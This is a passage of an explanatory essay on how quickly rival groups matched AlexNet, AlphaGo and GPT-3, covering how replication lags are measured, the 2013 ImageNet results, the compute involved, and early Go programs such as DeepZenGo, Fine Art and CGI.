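# How quickly others matched AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3, and what the delays show

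## What a replication lag is and why it might reveal shared resources

In artificial intelligence, a replication lag is the time between one group's advance and another group's matching it. Rivals have taken anywhere from months to years to catch up. The lag helps indicate how long a leading laboratory can expect to stay ahead. It may also indicate how many groups already had the computers, data and software that the advance required, which is harder to observe.

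Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet (2012), AlphaGo (2016) and GPT-3 (2020). More comes from the Go program AlphaGo Zero and from "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

AlexNet is a program that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered a version in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the right label was missing from this version's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most specialists had assumed that a vision system needed careful design by hand, and that training a general-purpose learning program on labelled pictures would never be enough.

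AlphaGo is a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion five games to nil. Observers had thought such a win was at least ten years away.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it could do tasks such as translation or three-digit arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. OpenAI had achieved this mostly by making an existing kind of model much bigger. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* recalled that many people had expected the gains from size to tail off, and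 participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that scale alone had done so much.

### What goes into such a system

All three systems use neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest case, the network produces an output for an example, a procedure called backpropagation uses the error to calculate how each parameter should change, each parameter is adjusted slightly in that direction, and the process repeats with the next examples. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

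Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplications that a computer can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw video-game scenes, are very good at that. The total amount of computing work, called compute, is commonly counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications) or in chip-days (one chip working for one day). AlexNet's training took two gaming GPUs five to six days, or 10 to 12 chip-days. For GPT-3, Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of similar models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses an estimate of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's chips had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and reportedly ran at 21% of it, so training took roughly 140,000 chip-days. Comparing chip-days understates how much more compute GPT-3 used than AlexNet, because each of OpenAI's chips did far more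 in a day than a gaming card of 2012, so FLOP is the safer unit for comparing systems from different years.

### Resource stocks, overhangs and the inference

A resource stock is the existing computing hardware, data and software that a new method can use as soon as it arrives. If the stock is larger than current methods can use, there is an overhang, and a new method can bring a sudden jump. The essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) illustrates this with the World Wide Web. In the early 1990s homes and offices already had computers, many with modems or network connections for e-mail, and the modems used telephone cables that already ran around the world. People had bought and laid all of this for other purposes, but the Web could use it from the start, and it quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name.

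*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) traces AlexNet to two earlier projects: ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford completed in 2009, and CUDA, the system that the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, so plenty of other people could presumably do the same once they knew it was worth doing.

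That last thought can be made more general. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new method. A rival that wants to match it must first notice the result and decide that it deserves the effort. It must then get hold of whatever hardware, data and staff it lacks, write and debug the software, and run the training:

lag = time to decide + time to acquire + time to build + time to train

The second term is close to zero for a group that already has everything the method needs, but it may be the largest of the four for a group that has to raise money, order chips and recruit engineers. The steps can overlap, so the lag may be shorter than their sum, but no step can take longer than the lag. A rival that catches up in seven months has therefore spent at most seven months acquiring what it needed, and it probably had most of it when it read the paper.

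If many different groups copy a method quickly, many groups probably already had what it requires. Slow copying, or copying by only a few groups, probably means that few had it, though this inference seems weaker than the first because a group may have everything it needs and still see no reason to start.

Staff make the second term harder to interpret. Part of what they bring is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is not in the paper. People acquire it by doing the work, and laboratories can acquire it by hiring them. One participant in the workshop on large language models compared training models like GPT-3 to a particle-accelerator experiment, because it takes many people with different kinds of expertise. A group could have the whole resource stock in the narrow sense (chips, data and code) and still lack those people.

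### When the clock starts and stops

Measuring a replication lag requires choosing a starting event, a test for what counts as a match, and a date for the follower. These choices can change the measured lag severalfold.

A replication lag can be measured from a private result, a paper or a public demonstration. DeepMind had beaten the European champion before its AlphaGo paper came out in January 2016. *Game over?* (2016), by the news agency AFP, reported the result on 27 January, before the match against the world champion Lee Sedol, who said he was confident of winning. AlphaGo beat him by four games to one in March, which made headlines worldwide according to RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A rival team that found the paper convincing could have started work in January, while a team whose managers wanted to see a world champion lose would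 have started two months later, a sizeable difference when the lag is only about a year.

The measured lag depends even more on which date is used for the follower. After GPT-3, DeepMind built Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that did better than GPT-3 on most of the tasks where a comparison was possible. According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It did not publish the model until December 2021. Counting from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, DeepMind caught up after 7 months if the end of training is used, and after about 19 months if publication is used.

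The start of this lag is open to argument as well. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020. In the other direction, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Cottier wrote in 2022, contains an estimate that OpenAI could have had its paper ready about four months before it appeared. The same pair of models then gives six different lags:

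| Starting clock | DeepMind finishes training Gopher (December 2020) | DeepMind publishes Gopher (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could have published, by Rethink Priorities' estimate (about January 2020) | about 11 months | about 23 months |
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | 7 months | about 19 months |
| OpenAI unveils GPT-3, by the AI Index's date (July 2020) | 5 months | about 17 months |

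The six measure different things, so none is a mistake. The time from the leader's publication to the end of the follower's training, which is 7 months, measures how quickly a rival can respond once it knows about an advance. Measuring how far apart the two laboratories were requires private dates at both ends. For an outsider, the relevant date was December 2021, when DeepMind published a model it had already had for a year.

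The 7-month figure is the best one for inferring resources because it excludes the time a finished model waits for publication, which is unrelated to what its makers had to acquire. If developers do not disclose when they trained a model, we have to use the publication date. The resulting lag is an upper limit, because the follower may have matched the leader before publishing.

### What counts as a match

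A follower can match a system by using the same design, by reaching the same score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), or by making something with the same practical use. A Go program that beats the best professionals meets the practical standard whatever its internal design.

Replicating a published system means deliberately trying to rebuild it with the same design and similar results. Emulating it means building a system of the same kind and comparable ability without copying the design exactly. Gopher emulated GPT-3, since it was larger and DeepMind changed some details of the architecture and assembled its own training text. Both count towards the replication lag, as long as the writer says which is meant.

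Rethink Priorities counts a model as a replication only if it has an identical architecture, is trained from random starting values, and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. By this test, the first replication of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after the original. It passed narrowly, with accuracy about 2% lower on average over 14 benchmarks, and Rethink Priorities concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

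Without OPT-175B, the 2022 record contains no replication of GPT-3, because the only other explicit attempt Cottier knew of, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded. The lag then becomes "more than two years" instead of 23 months. Yet DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months. A strict definition of replication can make an advance look hard to match when other developers simply preferred to build something slightly different.

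### The first follower and the rest

The first-follower lag is the replication lag of the first other group to match a system. Breadth is the number and kinds of groups that have matched it by a given date. A short first-follower lag shows that at least one rival had the means, but there may have been only one. The two measures point to different conclusions for GPT-3. DeepMind needed seven months to match it, but Cottier was 85% confident that two years after the paper, every publicly known model of this kind had come from well-funded companies or from partnerships that included one. The resources look widely available by the first measure but scarce by the second, so both are needed to infer how widely the resources were shared.

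It also matters how a follower came by its system. Rethink Priorities' report distinguishes four ways in which an AI model, a dataset or a technique can spread:

- **Open publication:** the original developers release the thing itself, or let someone else release it.
- **Replication:** another group rebuilds it, by the strict test above.
- **Incremental research:** another group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something comparable or better. Emulations usually arise this way.
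- **Multiple discovery:** two groups reach the same idea or result independently.

Leaks and espionage are further possibilities, which Cottier set aside because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

Open publication of a trained model can make an advance look easier to reproduce than it is, because anyone can download the model within hours without the hardware used to train it. As evidence about resources, breadth should therefore include only the groups that trained a matching system themselves. Published software and data are different because they add to the resources everyone can use. For instance, the Toronto team released its GPU code, which shortened the "time to build" for later groups.

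Independent discovery raises the opposite difficulty, since a group that was already on its way to the same result has not copied anything. Cottier doubts that this happened much with GPT-3, but he estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have found either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it (the regular relation between a model's size and its accuracy at predicting text) in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. That median is close to DeepMind's actual lag of seven months, so we cannot tell from the lag alone whether a laboratory imitated GPT-3 or was already close to the same result. This matters less for the question of resources, because a group that was about to make the same discovery must also have had the means to make it.

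### Looking back and looking forward

Current comparisons between leaders and followers often use a different measure, and the two are easy to confuse. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the follower is G points behind, the leader has been gaining *r* points a month and the follower gains *s*, then the backward-looking lag is G/*r* and the forward-looking lag is G/*s*. With a gap of 6 points, a leader that has been gaining 1.5 points a month was at the follower's level 4 months ago, but a follower that gains 1 point a month needs 6 months to reach the leader's current level. The two lags are equal only when both sides gain points at the same rate.

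*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty, Kimi K3 scored between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, which puts its backward-looking lag in that range. The strongest American model in the comparison was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. If recent trends held, the leading Chinese companies would reach its score about 8.6 to 8.8 months after its release, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole implied a lag of 11 months.

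The choice of index mattered at least as much as the direction in which the lag was measured. On another popular index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the backward-looking lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. The essay treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's as a measure of general ability, so the results again differ partly because they use different tests of what counts as catching up.

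The lags for AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 are forward-looking, meaning they run from the date of the leader's system to the date somebody matched it. All three systems have since been matched, so we can look up the lags without fitting a trend line. People can still disagree about which dates to use and what counts as a match.

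## AlexNet: many teams matched it within about a year

AlexNet's score of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest was its top-5 error, the share of the 100,000 test photographs whose correct label was not among its five guesses. Programs were allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several objects while its official label names only one. Top-1 error is stricter because it counts only the first guess.

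ImageNet's official 2012 results table lists two error rates for AlexNet, which its makers entered under the team name SuperVision. They got 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's 1.2 million training photographs. They lowered this to 15.3% by adding two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 18.2% for a single network. The fair comparison for a later team that used only the contest photographs is therefore 16.4%, or 18.2% if it trained just one network.

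A team trying to match AlexNet needed one or two gaming GPUs and the contest photographs, which registered teams could download. It also needed the Toronto paper and, preferably, *cuda-convnet*, the GPU code that Krizhevsky put online in June 2011, more than a year before the contest.

That code, *cuda-convnet*, could train convolutional networks, which are neural networks that apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. AlexNet is one of these, but Krizhevsky had extended the code to train it on two GPUs at once, and he did not release a version that could do this until July 2014. The public feature list also does not mention dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step. Without dropout, AlexNet learned its training photographs too closely and did worse on new ones. Hsu recounts that the Computer History Museum and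 Google released the complete program only in March 2025. The teams that followed in 2013 had to fill these gaps from the paper.

### The 2013 results table

The 2013 contest is the best evidence of how many teams matched AlexNet, because it used the same photographs as the 2012 contest and the scores are directly comparable. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 18 teams in the classification task. Judged by their best entries, eight teams beat AlexNet's better score of 15.3% error, and nine beat its other score of 16.4%. Only Clarifai used outside photographs, in its two best entries (11.2% and 11.5%), and it would have won without them. So all eight teams beat 15.3% with less data than AlexNet had used to reach it.

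| Team | Who they were | Best top-5 error without outside data | What the entry combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Startup of Matthew Zeiler | 11.7% | Several networks |
| NUS | National University of Singapore | 13.0% | Networks and an older hand-designed system |
| ZF | Zeiler and Rob Fergus, New York University | 13.5% | Five networks |
| Andrew Howard | Consultant working alone | 13.6% | Ten networks |
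| OverFeat | New York University | 14.2% | Seven networks |
| UvA-Euvision | University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision | 14.3% | Several networks |
| Adobe | Adobe and the University of Illinois | 15.2% | Six networks |
| VGG | University of Oxford | 15.2% | One network and a partly hand-designed system |
| CognitiveVision | Microsoft Research and Harbin Institute of Technology | 16.1% | Networks that learn broad categories before narrow ones |

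Some of these margins are too small to mean anything. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimates how much each score depended on the particular test photographs by repeatedly drawing random samples from them and rescoring the programs. The 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet's 15.3% runs from 14.9% to 15.7%, which includes Adobe's and Oxford's scores. Microsoft's entry similarly tied with the 16.4% score. It is more accurate to say that six teams clearly beat AlexNet and three tied with it.

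The teams were not all independent either. Zeiler belonged to both Clarifai and ZF, and Fergus to both ZF and OverFeat, so the nine teams amount to about seven separate groups. OverFeat's New York team also had unusual experience, because it included Yann LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s.

Amsterdam and Oxford are better evidence that outsiders could learn the method quickly. Both had entered the 2012 contest with hand-designed systems, which had error rates of 29.6% and 27.0%. A year later both had trained convolutional networks and roughly halved their error rates. Most of Oxford's improvement came from the network, which had an error rate of 17.7% by itself. Combining it with the older type of system lowered the error rate to 15.2%.

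Howard is the most striking case because he had no laboratory supporting him. In *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013), he describes starting from the public *cuda-convnet* code and keeping AlexNet's structure, except that he doubled the size of some layers, which did not help. Most of his improvement came from handling the photographs better. AlexNet used only a central square of each photograph, which discarded about 30% of the pixels, so Howard trained on pieces from the whole picture instead. He also varied the colours more and averaged predictions over several sizes and positions. These changes cut the error of a single network from 18.2% to 15.8%. Half of his ten networks worked at a higher resolution, and he saved time by starting these from networks he had already trained, so they needed 30 passes through the data instead of 90.

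### One GPU was usually enough

Six of the 18 teams said they trained their networks on a single GPU. Training took Clarifai 10 days per network, IBM 10 days, and a team from Orange Labs and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications a week. None of the nine teams that matched AlexNet reported using a computing cluster.

A winning entry took more than one training run, however. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, report that one of their networks took about 12 days to train on a GTX 580, the same gaming card used for AlexNet. Averaging five such networks gave them an error of 15.3% on the 2012 test. Training all five took about 60 chip-days, against 50 to 60 for the five networks behind AlexNet's 16.4% score. These final runs would take two months on one card or less than two weeks on five, and a team would also need time for earlier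 experiments. A university department could easily afford that much computing, unlike the 140,000 chip-days, on much faster chips, used to train GPT-3.

Even a home computer was enough to take part. One 2013 entry came from a self-employed man and a high-school student in California, who trained on a desktop with a single gaming GPU. They used a different method and had an error of 82%.

Others had trained convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet. Hsu mentions DanNet, which Dan Cireşan and colleagues built in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. It won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but those contests used smaller collections of images and persuaded few vision researchers to change their approach. This suggests that AlexNet's followers lacked a reason to try the method at ImageNet's scale more than they lacked the means.

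### Rebuilding the same network

Most of the successful teams changed AlexNet's design or added to it, so by the strict definition they emulated it. Yangqing Jia, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, set out to replicate it instead. Their contest entry, decaf, used the same architecture and almost the same training procedure. Its single network had an error of 19.2%, one percentage point worse than a single AlexNet network.

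The Berkeley team attributed the difference to skipping one step, in which AlexNet's makers randomly altered the colours of the training photographs so that the network would learn to recognise objects in different light. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013), a fuller account, says the team also squashed each photograph into a square, while AlexNet's makers cropped it and kept the proportions. It reports a top-1 error of 42.9%, against AlexNet's 40.7%. The AlexNet paper credits the colour changes with reducing top-1 error by just over one point, so the missing step may explain only about half of that gap.

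If we read Rethink Priorities' 2% threshold as percentage points, DeCAF counts as a successful replication of AlexNet on top-5 error but narrowly misses the threshold on top-1 error.

Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt AlexNet's exact architecture and got a top-5 error of 18.1%, against 18.2% for the original. Their top-1 error was also within 0.2 points. The published description was therefore complete enough for a skilled group to reproduce the result almost exactly.

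Zeiler and Fergus then improved on AlexNet. They had developed a way to trace the activity of a neuron in the middle of the network back to the pixels that caused it, producing a picture of what the neuron responds to. The pictures for AlexNet's first layer showed detectors for very coarse and very fine patterns but few for anything in between. The second layer contained false patterns, because the first layer moved across the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's detectors from 11 to 7 pixels across and cut the step from 4 pixels to 2. The error of a single network fell to 16.5%, and a combination of six networks reached 14.8%.

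### Teams that used the method and fell short

Seven other teams in 2013 trained convolutional networks and did not reach 16.4%:

- decaf, 19.2%
- IBM with the University of Illinois, 20.7%
- Deep Punx, from Saint Petersburg State University, 20.9%
- Minerva, from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, 21.7%
- Orange Labs in Beijing, 25.2%
- a second team from Orange Labs and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, 25.2%
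- Trimps, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, 26.2%

Sixteen of the 18 teams had the data, hardware and software to train a network like AlexNet, but only nine of them matched its results. The other two teams used different methods.

Hardware does not explain the difference very well. The second Orange team trained for a week on one GPU and had an error of 25.2%. Clarifai also used one GPU, trained for ten days, and had an error of 12.5% with a single network. Three extra days of training are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

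Microsoft's two teams are an even closer comparison because they shared two members, Kuiyuan Yang and Yalong Bai. CognitiveVision matched AlexNet with an error of 16.1%. Minerva's error was more than five points higher, although its software ran 30–40% faster than *cuda-convnet* on one GPU and could train a network with about 120 million parameters, twice as many as AlexNet. The Minerva team had tried several changes at once, including different kinds of neurons and extra connections between layers, and some of these may have increased the error.

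Small mistakes could ruin a result. When Deep Punx replaced the last layer of its network with a different kind of classifier, the error rose to 99.5%. Random guessing would give the same error, since five guesses among 1,000 labels include the right one 0.5% of the time. The program presumably had a bug.

A poor score did not always reflect a lack of skill. Trimps deliberately trained a small, fast network for only two days, and decaf's makers entered a single network to give other researchers a working reference version. But three of the seven teams did worse than Singapore's older hand-designed system, which alone had an error of 22.4%. In the first year, a team could have all the resources and still get better results with the old method.

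The University of Tokyo stayed with hand-designed systems. Its researchers had come second in 2012 with an error of 26.2%, and their 2013 entry reduced that only to 24.4%.

### The first match probably came much earlier

A yearly contest gives only an upper bound on the replication lag, because its results table doesn't show when each team first matched AlexNet. According to ImageNet, the full 2012 results came out on 13 October 2012. The organisers presented the 2013 results at a workshop on 7 December 2013 (ImageNet, 2013), but they had published them by 28 November, the date of a version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper that mentions them. Each of the nine teams therefore had a lag of at most 13 and a half months, and any of them could have matched AlexNet many months earlier.

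Counting from December 2012, when the Toronto team formally published its paper at a conference, would shorten the lag by about two months, but it would still be unclear when the followers finished.

Teams could check their progress between contests. In January 2013 the organisers opened a server that scored new programs on the 2012 test (their news page misprints the date as January 2012). A group could therefore have confirmed that winter that it had matched AlexNet, without announcing it.

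The earliest dated evidence comes from Google. Rosenberg (2013) explains in *Improving Photo Search* that Google engineers built and trained models similar to AlexNet after the October contest, using the company's own software for large neural networks. On Google's test photographs, the models had twice the average precision of the other approaches they had tried. Average precision measures how well a system finds the right photographs without including wrong ones. Google then bought the rights to the Toronto team's technology and adapted it to run on billions of images. Google (2013) announced the resulting photo search on 23 May 2013, a little over seven months after the contest results.

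Google is thus probably the best candidate for first follower, with a lag of at most seven months. That includes the time spent turning a model into a product, so its first successful model must have come earlier. But Rosenberg gives no ImageNet score, and Google trained on a different set of about 2,000 categories with 5,000 photographs each, so the match was in practical use rather than on the benchmark. Google also bought the original technology and hired the people who had made it, but by Rosenberg's account it trained its own models before the purchase, which suggests that it could have continued alone.

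The next dated results are academic. The Berkeley team described its replication in October 2013, 12 months after the contest, and Zeiler and Fergus published theirs in November. From the public record, we can therefore say only that the first match on ImageNet itself came within about a year.

The speed of Google's response is also weaker evidence about shared resources than the contest table, because Google had far more computers and engineers than most groups. The nine teams of 2013 took longer, or at least reported later, but they included universities and a man working alone.

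### Wider adoption in 2014

The 2014 contest attracted 36 teams across all its tasks, up from 24, and almost all of them used convolutional networks. In the classification results that ImageNet published for entries without outside data, 13 of 22 teams had an error below 15.3% and 15 were below 16.4%, so AlexNet's 2012 score would have put it in the lower half of the table. Google won with 6.7%, followed by Oxford with 7.3%.

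The weaker teams improved even more. Among teams that used convolutional networks, the highest error rate fell from 26.2% in 2013 to 18.8% in 2014. Orange Labs and its university partner went from 25.2% to 15.2%. The Tokyo researchers added a network to their hand-designed features and reached 18.3%. The hardware they needed had been available all along, so these gains probably came mostly from better software, published advice and practice.

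Google's winning entry drew on ideas and people from other groups. Szegedy (2014), in *Building a deeper understanding of images*, credits Howard with several ideas that the team extended, mainly about how to sample pieces of a photograph during training and testing. The team included Jia, from decaf, and Pierre Sermanet, from OverFeat. It trained its network on DistBelief, Google's system for spreading the work over many machines, so the leading entry was no longer trained on a desktop computer.

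Most other groups could now use much better public software than *cuda-convnet*. The Berkeley researchers followed decaf with Caffe, a free library for training and running convolutional networks. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) report in *Caffe* that the library could process over 40 million images a day on one GPU and that researchers, large companies and startups were using it. Oxford built its 2014 entry on Caffe, which three other classification teams cited.

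Caffe also came with networks its makers had already trained. Donahue and colleagues had promised to release decaf's parameters in 2013, and Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues released a version of their best network from *OverFeat* (2013) that other programs could use to analyse images. Trained networks were valuable because much of what they had learned from ImageNet also applied to other pictures. Zeiler and Fergus tested this on Caltech-101, a much smaller collection of photographs, with 30 training examples per category. A network already trained on ImageNet was right 86.5% of the time after they retrained only its last layer, compared with 46.5% for one trained from scratch.

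From then on, a group could use a network like AlexNet without being able to train one. The decaf software could run a trained network without a GPU, at about 40 images a second on an ordinary eight-core computer. One University of Tokyo team entered the 2014 object-detection task with pre-trained Caffe models, so its entry does not count towards the number of groups that could train such a network.

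## AlphaGo: the first programs to catch up, 2016 to 2018

Matching AlexNet required training one kind of network, whereas AlphaGo used a search procedure to combine four trained parts. Rival teams also had no shared test for comparing their programs with AlphaGo. Still, within ten months of the AlphaGo paper, a Japanese program beat a famous professional in a game without a handicap.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players have about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. The best programs of 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that lead to more wins. These programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

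### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Silver and colleagues kept the tree search and added neural networks, which they trained in three stages:

1. A "policy network" learned to predict strong players' moves from 28.4 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, while the best previous result from another group was 44.4%. A cruder predictor, trained on games from a second server, was right only 24.2% of the time but more than 1,000 times faster.
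2. A copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. The networks played another 30 million games. DeepMind took one position from each and trained a "value network" to predict the winner. When it had used whole games between people instead, the network memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone.

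During a match, each step of the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves a strong player might choose and relies more on results as they accumulate. When the search reaches a new position, the value network estimates the outcome, the fast predictor plays the game to its end, and the program averages the estimate and the result. If the estimate is 0.4, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and the quick game ends in a win, the position scores 0.7. The program uses this score to update the average of every move that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

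The search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the copy improved by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play helped mainly by supplying games to train the value network.

### What it cost, and what DeepMind published

DeepMind used 50 GPUs to train the policy network for about three weeks, improve a copy of it for one day and train the value network for one week. That is about 1,450 chip-days, well over 100 times AlexNet's figure but only about 1% of GPT-3's. The total excludes earlier experiments and the computation used to play the 30 million games.

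The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 ran on 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs, but most of this hardware added little. It was rated 3,140 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs was rated 2,890, and one with only two GPUs was rated 2,738. The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. A team that could train good networks could therefore have played at nearly AlphaGo's level on one well-equipped machine.

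The paper described the networks' layout and inputs, the training settings and the constants used in the search, but DeepMind did not release the code or the trained parameters (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019, *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*). Rival programmers began discussing the paper on the day it appeared. When Huang, one of its lead authors, announced it on the computer Go mailing list, a programmer signing as Hideki admired the value network and the "surprising power of the cloud". He was presumably Hideki Kato, who worked on the Japanese program Zen.

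### Facebook had part of the recipe already

Facebook's program Darkforest predates the AlphaGo paper, so it doesn't count as a follower. Its developers had been working on it since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network trained to predict the next three moves instead of just one. Training took about two weeks on four GPUs, or 56 chip-days. The network predicted the next move correctly 57.1% of the time, about as often as AlphaGo's, though the two were tested on different games.

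Darkforest combined this network with tree search but had no value network. Running on 44 GPUs, it was only about level with the best older programs. In March 2016 it came second to Zen in the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. It then lost to the professional Kobayashi Koichi despite starting with three stones already on the board, as Uberdude (2016) reported in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*.

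Darkforest's lack of a value network explains some of the gap. AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416 when DeepMind removed its value network. That was still almost 500 points above Crazy Stone, so even this version was apparently much stronger than Darkforest, which had similar parts. Tian and Zhu also built a fast move predictor that was slightly more accurate than AlphaGo's, but their program played worse with it than with hand-written rules taken from an open-source program. Getting the parts to work well together evidently took skill beyond knowing which parts to use.

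### DeepZenGo

Zen was the personal project of Yoji Ojima, who lacked the means to develop deep learning alone. In early 2016, the forum user pookpooi posted a translation of the announcement of a new version, DeepZenGo, in *Deep Zen Go*. Ojima had approached Dwango, a Japanese video-sharing company, which provided support and a deep-learning specialist. Researchers at the University of Tokyo and the developer of a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) also joined. The team hoped to beat AlphaGo in six months to a year, and thought it was about 500 Elo points stronger than Zen.

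DeepZenGo reached 9 dan, the top rank on KGS, in September 2016, according to *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association. The association then arranged three even games in November against Cho Chikun, whom many had considered the world's best player in the 1980s. Cho won the first and third games, and DeepZenGo won the second on 20 November. The American Go E-Journal's *Cho defeats Deep Zen Go; Game 2 Tonight at 11* (2016) reported that Michael Redmond, another 9-dan professional, judged that the program had played the opening and middle of the first game at professional level but lost it in the endgame.

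DeepZenGo played the match on one machine with 44 processor cores and four GPUs, according to specifications the forum user trout posted in *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*. This fits DeepMind's finding that match play did not require a large cluster. We cannot infer from the specifications how much computing Dwango provided for training.

In March 2017 DeepZenGo played three leading professionals in the World Go Championship. It lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of South Korea, and beat Iyama Yuta of Japan (*World Go Championship 2017*).

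The loss to Mi shows a risk of following a published design closely. White receives extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. AlphaGo's value network assumed a komi of 7.5, and so did DeepZenGo's, but the championship used 6.5. The difference rarely matters, but Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) cite this game in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* as a case where it did.

### Fine Art and CGI

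The Chinese internet company Tencent built Fine Art. *Densei matches* reports that the program won the UEC Cup of 18–19 March 2017, with DeepZenGo second. This result shows only that Fine Art was at least a serious rival to DeepZenGo by then. Tencent may have reached professional level months earlier, and it is unclear how much hardware it used.

In January 2018 Fine Art beat the Chinese world champion Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the International Go Federation's report of the game, dated 19 January. AlphaGo had beaten Ke in May 2017, but in games without a handicap.

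CGI came from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, with research funding from the Taiwanese government. It is the best evidence of what a group could do without a large company behind it. Wu and colleagues largely followed AlphaGo's recipe and reported using a machine with four GTX 980 Ti gaming cards for their experiments. Playing 30 million games took about three weeks, and training a value network took two more. Together, these two steps took about 140 chip-days, not counting the policy network.

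Their improved policy network was weaker than DeepMind's, winning 70% of its games against the open-source program Pachi, compared with 85% for AlphaGo's. But their value network improved on the original design by giving a separate estimate for each of 41 values of komi and predicting who would own each point of the board. With this network, CGI won 67.6% of its games against a version with an ordinary value network.

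CGI came sixth in the UEC Cup in March 2016. At the World AI Go Open in August 2017, it won all five of its preliminary games, including those against DeepZenGo and Fine Art. DeepZenGo then beat Fine Art in the semi-final and CGI in the final, according to the results in a forum thread started by kris (2017), *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*. These were single games, so they aren't enough to rank the three programs, but they suggest that CGI's university team had roughly caught up with the two company-backed ones.

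The final training runs probably accounted for little of CGI's delay. About 17 months passed between its sixth-place finish and its win over Fine Art, while the self-play games and a value network took about five weeks of computing. Most of the remaining time presumably went into writing, testing and improving the program.

### The lag depends on which AlphaGo was the target

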